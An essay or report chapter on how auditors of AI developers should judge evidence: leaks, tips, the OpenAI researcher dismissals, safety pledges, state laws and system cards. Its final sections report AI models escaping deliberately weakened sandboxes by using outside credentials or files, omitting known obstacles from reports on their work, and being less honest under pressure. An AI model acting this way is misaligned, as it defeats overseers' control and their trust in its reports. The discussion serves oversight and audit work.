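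The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Congress had allowed benefit hearings to receive evidence that courtroom rules would keep out, and the system had to decide an enormous number of claims. Perales could also have asked for subpoenas to question the doctors, but he never did.

The decision challenges the audit rule less than it first appears to. The doctors were named, had examined the patient themselves and could have been questioned, so an auditor could have admitted their reports too. A later court refused to go much further. According to Mass Legal Services' *Browne V. Richardson*, it held that a report by a doctor who had only read the file could not support a denial on its own, and called the report "hearsay based on hearsay".

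Still, *Perales* shows that a fair procedure can weigh hearsay instead of banning it. The benefits system in that case had safeguards that a private auditor lacks, including subpoenas, a hearing for the other side and an appeal. Without them, an auditor has more reason to be strict, although an audit regime that acquired them could reasonably relax the rule.

PCAOB standards require financial auditors to ask a company's management and audit committee about tips and complaints concerning its financial reporting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, audit committees of listed companies must have a procedure for anonymous complaints from employees. A tip may lead the auditor to test an account more closely, and the auditor then bases any finding on the result of that test.

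### The case against exclusion

The rule can favour the developer with the most to hide. A developer holds the records that would authenticate a leaked document, and it has power over the employees who could confirm a story. If it withholds the records and the employees stay silent, the allegation is excluded, while the developer's denial is admitted because it comes from a named organisation and is easy to authenticate.

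In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Warren and Trahan recounted that a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India used GPT-4 before its release and before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported the test. Until that reversal, a strict auditor would have had an admissible denial of a true allegation.

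People inside a company may also have good reasons not to give their names, including secrecy agreements and fear of dismissal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises a letter from August 2024 in which a US senator asked OpenAI about allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements that might stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns, but an employee may still not want to risk signing a statement.

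The best numbers on this side come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest global study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, and external audit no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and 14% of tips were anonymous, so roughly 6% of all the frauds came to light through an anonymous tip. Organisations with a formal reporting mechanism lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Better-run organisations may be more likely to have such mechanisms, so these figures don't prove that the mechanisms cause the difference.

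An auditor who ignored tips would probably miss a lot. But ACFE collected cases that fraud examiners had already investigated, so tips that turned out to be false are not in the data. The 43% is the share of detected frauds that began with a tip, not the share of tips that are true, which could be much higher or lower. The study also covers theft, corruption and false accounts, and nobody has comparable figures for misleading claims about AI safety. It therefore gives auditors a strong reason to follow up tips, but no reason to base findings on them alone.

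### Whether calling it a lead is enough

Defenders of the rule reply that it restricts only what an auditor may base a finding on, and that the auditor can still investigate the tip. If, say, one anonymous tip in five were true, an auditor who turned every tip into a finding would be wrong four times out of five. An auditor who instead asked the company about each tip would spend a few hours on each false one and might identify all the true ones.

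That reply is convincing when the auditor has inside access. If a tip alleges that outside testers had only four days with a model, the auditor can request the access logs and interview the people who set up the accounts. The reply is much less convincing when the auditor works from the public record and can write to the company but may never get an answer. Without an answer, the auditor can't confirm even a true allegation, and calling it a lead doesn't help the public.

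It also assumes that auditors follow up on leads. To let others check this, an auditor can log the date each lead arrived, the question it raised, the people the auditor asked and the outcome. The published report can then give the number of unresolved leads. The first request is usually to preserve records. Republican state attorneys general made that request to OpenAI in August 2026, in a letter that also demanded protection for whistleblowers, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

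If the company neither confirmed nor disproved a lead, repeating the allegation in the report would give it much of the weight of a finding, while saying nothing would protect the company. A reasonable compromise is to report what information is missing: "The company did not state how long the testers had access." The result on that criterion is then "not established", even if the company denied the allegation, because it would probably do so whether or not the allegation was true.

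The rules of evidence apply to findings, not to urgent warnings. If a tip suggests that people could be hurt soon, the auditor should immediately take it to someone with the power to act, without waiting for admissible evidence.

Auditors will still leave some true allegations out of their findings. For auditors with good access, this is probably an acceptable loss in exchange for findings that readers can trust. The loss is greater for auditors who have only public material, and they should say so in their reports.

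### How a lead becomes evidence

A lead becomes evidence when the auditor obtains something that passes the tests on its own. The company may confirm a document, a witness may testify to it under oath, a court may accept it as an exhibit, or other people may reproduce a reported result. Evidence obtained this way usually proves less than the original claim.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set rules for the company's chatbots. Some passages allowed the chatbots to flirt with children. Before Meta responded, an auditor without Reuters' access had only a news report describing a document of unknown origin. Meta then confirmed the document's authenticity. According to the Reuters text in Taipei Times (2025), the company said it had removed those passages after receiving questions earlier that month. Salon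 (2025) reported that a spokesman called the examples about minors "erroneous".

After Meta's confirmation, a finding could rest on the fact that its internal standards had contained the passages, because Meta had admitted something that hurt it. The confirmation didn't prove that any chatbot had followed the passages with a real child, which would take conversation logs or tests of the product. It also didn't settle how the passages got into the standards. The document recorded approval by legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, whereas Meta described an error.

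The case also shows how quickly a retelling can depart from its source. Relying on the Reuters report, Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised the guidelines until the report made them public. Meta said it made the change after the reporters' questions but before publication. The difference is small, but it could matter to an auditor checking how the company responds to problems.

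In November 2025, Richard Weiss published a long document on the forum LessWrong that he had got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce. It described the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Language models often invent plausible documents, so a single output would have proved very little. Weiss ran the model many times and kept the wording on which the runs agreed. The agreement between runs made random invention unlikely, but it could not show who had written the text.

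In early December Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that the extracted text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She added that such extractions were not always completely accurate, though most were faithful. An auditor could then rely on the document's existence and its use in training, but not on the exact wording of any sentence. Anthropic published an official constitution for Claude in January 2026, but it is the wrong version to cite for a finding about the earlier document.

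Sworn testimony that a document exists does not prove the document's claims. In 2024 Transformer repeated reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. In October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. His testimony is good evidence that he wrote the memo. But he also testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so the memo was itself second-hand for many of the events it described.

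Court papers need the same care. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges its facts "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but may not know first-hand. The complaint is authentic and has a named author, so it proves that the state made these allegations. Its count of more than 80 losses of control is stronger evidence than the rest, because the Attorney General wrote that the count came from OpenAI's own admission to his office, and the office knows first-hand what OpenAI told it. OpenAI's own written answer would be better evidence if it became an exhibit.

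In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board warning of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and relied on two unnamed sources, who connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") and described the letter as one of several grievances behind the dismissal. The Verge then cited another unnamed source, who said the board had never received such a letter.

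A project called Q* almost certainly existed, since Altman soon afterwards called the reports an "unfortunate leak", but little else is established. No copy of the letter seems to have become public, and no one has come forward as its author. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that the board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That finding also has a weakness, because employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Transformer.

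The story became simpler in the retelling. In 2024, Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* recalled it as claims that the board had fired Altman over fears of a powerful secret model. An auditor could treat the letter as a reason to ask OpenAI how staff bring dangerous discoveries to the board, but not as the basis for a finding about a dangerous discovery.

### The OpenAI dismissals, statement by statement

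In October 2026 two sides gave conflicting accounts of the same events, mostly under their own names. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The fullest account is the *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. Its security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the researchers had disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed the company's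 statement and several of the researchers' posts, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) included further replies from OpenAI.

| Statement | Who made it | How an auditor should class it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation | OpenAI and the researchers | Both sides accept it |
| Balesni and Korbak used disappearing messages on Signal | OpenAI and the researchers | Both sides accept it, but disagree about whether it was improper |
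| Wang had access to an executive's inbox | OpenAI and Wang | Both sides accept it; OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem |
| OpenAI told Korbak orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR | Korbak | First-hand, as evidence of what he heard |
| OpenAI told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Balesni | First-hand; his view that this implied a leak is inference |
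| Wang opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | Wang | First-hand, from someone with an interest in the outcome |
| The three never shared confidential information outside the company | The researchers | First-hand denials, from people with an interest |
| Greenblatt did not leak confidential information to the press | Greenblatt | First-hand denial, from someone with an interest |
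| The three violated clear policies on sensitive information | OpenAI | The company's conclusion, without published evidence |
| The dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns | OpenAI | The company's account of its own motive |
| Safety concerns were the real reason, and the stated reasons were a pretext | Korbak and Balesni | Inference |
| People inside OpenAI are hearing "vague rumors" about the three | Wang | Hearsay |
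| OpenAI may use the dismissals to pull back from METR | The researchers | Prediction; OpenAI later signed an agreement with METR |

The public record does not establish whether OpenAI retaliated against the three. Korbak's account of his meeting is first-hand, but it may not cover all of the company's reasons, and he was not present when it made the decision. OpenAI knows its reasons, but it has not identified the information it says the three mishandled. Its spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel and that using it was not the only reason. The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. These statements are consistent with either serious misconduct or a pretext.

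Public opinion adds no evidence here. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but most of those people presumably had only the same public statements to go on.

An auditor with inside access could learn much more from the policies in force when the messages were sent, the investigation file, and whatever the decision-makers wrote to each other before the dismissals. The best evidence might be how OpenAI treated other staff. The claim of retaliation would be much stronger if OpenAI had tolerated the same use of Signal by employees who had never criticised it, and weaker if it had fired others for similar breaches.

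The House Democrats made good use of the dispute as a lead. According to Constantin, they gave OpenAI until 13 November to say what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Their description of the three as "apparent whistleblowers" was their own inference.

### Protected channels for whistleblowers

California and Illinois both legally protect some employees of frontier developers who report what they know. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they make certain reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Other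 employees in California have a more general protection when they report violations of law, which, according to Kodama and Chen, can include false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of the developer's published safety policy.

Illinois adopted nearly the same rules. It protects reports to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. A developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports, which partly addresses the problem of secrecy agreements. The Illinois General Assembly also meant to exempt the reports from public-records requests, but the exemption appears to cite the wrong section of the act.

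Both states require large frontier developers to provide an internal process for anonymous reports and to give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. In Illinois, the company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report.

This process can produce company records of an anonymous claim. The claim itself remains a lead, but the dated entry, the monthly updates and the papers for the directors can show when the company received the warning and what it did next. An auditor with inside access can ask for these records with identifying details removed.

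Neither state's frontier AI law lists outside auditors or evaluators among the protected recipients. The Illinois act leaves out even the auditor that it requires a large developer to hire. The three OpenAI researchers could not count on SB 53 to protect what they told METR or Greenblatt, though it might cover concerns they raised with managers, depending on what they reported. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before making a disclosure.

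An auditor can close some of this gap with a written agreement before the work begins. In it, the company can promise to let staff speak to the auditor in private, state which subjects and messaging tools are allowed, and promise not to discipline anyone for an interview within those limits. Korbak asked for clear rules like these after his dismissal, according to Hindustan Times. If a company refuses, the auditor should record the refusal and give less weight to what its employees say in interviews.

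## Public communications: announcements, policies and commitments

Companies publish a lot about their own safety work, and most of it passes the tests that leaks and rumours fail. But it is hard to work out what a statement commits the company to and what the statement can be used to prove.

This class of evidence includes:

- safety frameworks, with their danger thresholds and promised safeguards
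- usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model
- signed commitments, such as the pledges companies made to the White House in 2023 and the accord they signed there in 2026
- announcements and blog posts
- executives' posts and interviews
- testimony to legislatures

A usage policy mostly binds customers. When a customer breaks it, the company has broken a promise only if the company said it would prevent or punish that use.

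### Whether a statement speaks for the company

Anything a company issues under its own name counts as the company's statement. When an individual makes a statement, the auditor considers the person's job, as with the engineer who posted about the testers. The auditor also considers whether the person presented it as the company's position and whether the company later repeated or corrected it. A chief executive describing the company's own model nearly always speaks for the company, but their guess about when AI will cure cancer is a personal view. A researcher can describe her own project with authority, but she can't commit the company to a release policy.

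Even an authoritative statement may be less exact than the document behind it. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Sam Altman wrote on X that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework", referring to OpenAI's safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI was treating the model as High without definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. An auditor could conclude that OpenAI classified the model as High, but not that tests had shown that it reached the threshold.

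An article about an interview contains only what the reporter chose to keep, so the auditor should look for the recording or a full transcript. For testimony, the auditor needs the official record, including any written answers the witness sent after the hearing, because those may correct what the witness said aloud.

### Commitments, factual claims, opinions and forecasts

One announcement can contain several kinds of statement, so the auditor has to sort it sentence by sentence. Alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune. This is a commitment, and the announcement proves that OpenAI made it but not that any developer received the credits. OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards included automated monitoring, which is a factual claim that the auditor would need logs or a product test to confirm. OpenAI called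 its approach "precautionary", which is an opinion, and an auditor can do little with it beyond recording that OpenAI described itself this way.

A forecast is not a false statement merely because events turn out differently, but it does show what the company expected. A company that predicts in January that its next model will probably find unknown software flaws can't credibly say in June that this ability surprised it.

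Some remarks combine an admission with a judgement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. That judgement about compliance depends on facts about the strike, and by his own account he did not have all of them. An auditor would have to get those facts from someone who had them.

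### Turning a pledge into a criterion

A pledge is usually too vague to audit, so the auditor has to rewrite it as a criterion that specifies who must do what, by when and under what conditions.

In a typical example from the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to set up detailed red-teaming for every new model "within scope" that they released to the public in a major launch. They said this work would include "drawing on independent domain experts". In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commitment in an appendix.

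| Element | In the pledge | In the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Companies" | The company that signed |
| Action | Drawing on independent domain experts | At least one qualified outside expert tested the model |
| Date | None | Before the company released the model to the public |
| Condition | A major public release "within scope" | The model was more powerful overall than any the company had already produced |

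The auditor supplied the date and the number of experts, choosing the least demanding values that still make sense of the pledge. A company that fails the criterion therefore has little basis for disputing the result. The auditor should publish these choices and show them to the company before collecting evidence.

An auditor also needs to check the wording of the condition, because the White House changed it. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. In September, when eight more companies signed, they covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company catching up with GPT-4 could release a model much better than its last one without the commitments applying to it.

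The verb matters at least as much. Here is the same promise in five versions:

| Wording | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will have outside experts test every major model before release" | One major model released without such a test |
| "We aim to have outside experts test every major model before release" | No serious attempt, such as no budget and no invitations to testers |
| "We will work toward outside testing of every major model" | No progress over a reasonable period |
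| "We will have outside experts test major models where appropriate" | A skipped test that the company has no reasonable grounds for skipping |
| "We may ask outside experts to test our models" | Nothing |

An auditor can check a pledge that a company "will" do something by looking for the result, which is sometimes public. Checking an "aim to" pledge requires evidence of effort, which is mostly in budgets, emails and meeting notes, so an auditor who has only public material can rarely show that a company kept or broke one.

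Even firmly worded commitments can be ambiguous. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks.

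An auditor should start from the framework's text as it stood on the day of release and report the finding under each reading. Under OpenAI's reading, the auditor would also need evidence of how autonomous the model was. OpenAI's explanation is good evidence of how the company understood the rule, and it was public before the watchdog complained. But OpenAI published it with the release it justified, so it deserves less weight than an explanation published months earlier.

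### When a false statement breaks the law

This dispute had legal as well as reputational stakes because California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, as Kodama and Chen explain. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. A frontier developer may not make them about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer also may not make them about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. A blog post or an interview could break these bans, which are not limited to formal documents.

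The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same bans, and so does the Illinois act. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, these penalties apply only to large developers, and private citizens can't sue for them. The bans don't cover a false claim about privacy, for example, unless it also concerns catastrophic risk or the framework, though other laws may cover it.

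All three states make an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and both conditions must hold. Suppose a company announces that it ran every test its framework requires, but an engineer had skipped one and recorded it as done. If the company had no reason to doubt the record, the exception probably protects the announcement. If two colleagues had reported the skipped test and nobody read their message, a court could find the statement unreasonable even if the executive who approved it was honest. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among the amendments that narrowed SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

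The good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation. In the example, the company might owe no penalty for the announcement and still owe one for the missing test.

An auditor can show that a statement was false by comparing it with the facts. Showing that it was unlawful also requires establishing what the company knew at the time, which usually takes internal records. An auditor without those records can report that the statement was inaccurate and leave the legal question to the state's attorney general.

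### The White House commitments study

Wang and colleagues carried out the most systematic check of the 2023 pledges. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed, which gave 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored every item, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

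The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that someone could steal to copy a model. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir's score. The 17% average is consistent with a score of zero, and the 23% average with the 100% shown in the detailed table. The study's conclusion holds with either average, but an auditor who wanted to cite Palantir's score would have to ask which is right.

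A zero in this study means only that the researchers did not find enough published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some indicators were also stricter than the pledge. For example, companies had promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but they scored a point only if there was evidence that they did share it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored that point.

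High scores can mislead as well. The average score for watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a positive step even where the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

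### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

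| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The index is broader and more current than the White House study, but harder to check. The experts could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't trace a C+ back to the evidence. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

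The choice of indicators and experts matters too. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could oppose that ban and still test its models carefully. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add the safeguards they need.

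The grades are the experts' opinions, so an auditor can use them only as leads to the underlying documents.

### What a low score shows

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Answering gave the experts more evidence, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so not answering probably lowered the other four companies' scores. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer questions about them. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, and the published grades don't show how much of the fall came from that. Not answering can't explain all of xAI's result, because it also got an F for current harms, where the grade relies heavily on benchmarks and reported incidents.

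A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that the practice doesn't exist when companies that have it would usually mention it. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to advertise the scheme to get reports. Suppose that only 10% of companies with such a scheme would fail to mention it, while all companies without one say nothing. An auditor who started at even odds and found no mention would then be about 91% confident that there was no scheme. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about programmes to catch insiders who steal model weights, because publishing the details could help a thief. If 60% of companies with such a programme didn't mention it, finding no mention would leave the auditor only about 63% confident that there was none. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two cases is realistic.

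If the company promised to publish something and didn't, that is a breach, and the auditor doesn't need to infer anything. Otherwise, the auditor should report finding no public evidence of the practice and list the places searched. The auditor should also ask the company directly and set a deadline for a reply, because silence after a specific question is stronger evidence than never having raised the subject.

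### Judging a company by the wrong policy

A common mistake is to judge a company's action by a policy it had already replaced or not yet adopted at the time. This is easy to do because policies in this industry change often. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, so a defence contract breaches such a ban only if the ban was still in force when the company signed.

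To establish which version of a policy applied, the auditor can build a timeline showing when each version took effect, when it was replaced, and when the conduct occurred. Suppose a framework promises outside testing before every release. On 20 April the company publishes a new version without that promise, and on 5 May it releases a model that no outsider has tested. The company has not broken its framework, but the auditor can still report that it dropped the promise 15 days before a release that would have broken it. Readers will probably want to know that. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a justification for a material change, and the auditor can check whether it did.

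The date on the website may not show which version of the framework applied. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, so staff may follow a new version for up to a month before the public can see it. The auditor has to ask when the company adopted the new version and, if possible, get a record of the decision.

A developer may answer a complaint about last year's release by pointing to a much better policy that it adopted afterwards. That policy is evidence of what the company promises now, and may suggest that it saw a problem, but it is not evidence of how the company handled the release.

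Laws also change, so summaries of them can be out of date. A summary in National Law Review describes New York's ban as covering only knowing falsehoods and omissions in documents produced under the act, but the legislature has since repealed that text. An auditor who relied on the summary would look for proof that the company knew its statement was false, which the current law does not require, and might ignore a misleading interview that the current law covers.

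## Model and system cards

A system card is usually the most detailed document a developer publishes about a model. It contains test results, admissions and version names that announcements leave out. But it is the company's own account, so its favourable claims need outside support, and an auditor has to assess each claim separately.

### From two pages to three hundred

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every trained model come with a one- to two-page document stating what it was for, which data its makers had used, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs and gave its error rates by age and sex.

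Developers still publish model cards but have changed what goes in them. The newsletter article *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares the original idea to a nutrition label and says competition has led the leading companies to disclose little about architecture and write mostly about safety testing. Many of them call the document a system card because customers use a model together with filters, instructions and tools.

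Cards have also become very long. The one for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs to 319 pages, according to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, one of a series of commentaries on new cards. Judging by two others in the series, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a card from late 2026 typically contains:

- a short account of training
- tests of dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research
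- the company's decision on whether the model reaches a danger threshold in its safety framework
- tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- the safeguards, and how well they resist people trying to get round them
- results from outside testers

Anthropic adds an assessment of the model's welfare, and OpenAI a section on how its own staff use the model.

Cards contain bad news too. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

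### The card as a legal document

The Illinois General Assembly requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet the requirement by including all this in a system card or model card. California's SB 53 contains the same rule.

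Checking a card against that list takes an hour or two, and a missing item is a breach however good the rest of the card is. But the act requires only summaries from a large developer. The company does not have to disclose how many times it ran a test or which tools it used, so a card can comply fully and still give an outsider no way to check its numbers.

The Illinois act also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The provision that lets a card replace the report mentions the two paragraphs on contents but not the one on format. A company that publishes its results only as images of charts in a PDF might therefore satisfy the first two paragraphs and fail the third, though the act doesn't define "machine-readable".

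Requiring a company to publish information also doesn't provide anyone to check it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing consumer and privacy agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. It recommends against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify unless the law also creates a process for verifying them. The yearly audits in Illinois are such a process, but they don't start until 2028.

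### Eight questions for one claim

Most claims in a card look like a sentence with a number in it. Before relying on one, the auditor answers eight questions from the card itself, noting the page for each answer and writing "not stated" where there is none:

1. Which exact version of the model produced the number?
2. What did the test ask the model to do, and what counted as success?
3. Under what conditions did it run: tools, time, number of attempts, reasoning effort?
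4. What is the number compared with, and did the other model take the same test?
5. What result would have crossed the company's threshold?
6. Which safeguards were switched on?
7. Who ran the test?
8. What is left out?

The version tested matters even when an outside group did the testing. METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card concerns an early version, which, as thezvi quotes, "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR's results are therefore evidence about a closely related model rather than the released one.

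One result can look like several, depending on how the comparison is expressed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a test, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The difference can be reported as 8.3 percentage points, a 10.2% relative improvement, or a 44% fall in the share of flaws missed. All three are correct, so an auditor should record the two original rates and recalculate the comparison. The auditor should also check that both models ran under the same restrictions, since Opus 5.5 was tested with its safeguards disabled.

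Cards are often weakest on thresholds. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that experts working without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biology threshold. thezvi agreed but objected that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed the decision. Without that number, an auditor cannot confirm that Anthropic applied a rule.

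Even with a numerical threshold, an imprecise measurement can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was whether its models were doubling the pace of its own progress. thezvi gives an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. An auditor who read only the card would have missed Anthropic's statement, in a securities filing the day after the release, that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

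Identifying what a card omits takes the auditor the most work. The auditor can compare the card with the company's safety framework, which may require a test that the card never mentions, and with the company's previous card. If a test has been dropped since the previous card, the company may have had a good reason, such as every model now getting full marks, but it should be able to explain why.

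### The sandbox result for Claude Mythos 5.2

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic placed its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and recorded how often they used credentials or files left outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 39% for Mythos 5. An auditor would take the figures from the card rather than a news site, but would ask the same eight questions about them.

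| Question | The 3.1% figure |
|---|---|
| Version | Mythos 5.2; the auditor also needs the identifier of the tested copy |
| Test | More than 1,800 scenarios; the model "fails" if it uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
| Conditions | A deliberately weakened sandbox; the model could solve most scenarios only by escaping |
| Comparison | Opus 5.5, 3.3%; Sonnet 5.5, 5.1%; Mythos 5.1, 21%; Mythos 5, 39% |
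| Threshold | No pass mark reported; Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low |
| Safeguards | To be confirmed; Anthropic switched product safeguards off in a similar test |
| Who ran it | Anthropic; three outside groups also tested the underlying model |
| Left out | How often the model went outside without using anything it found there |

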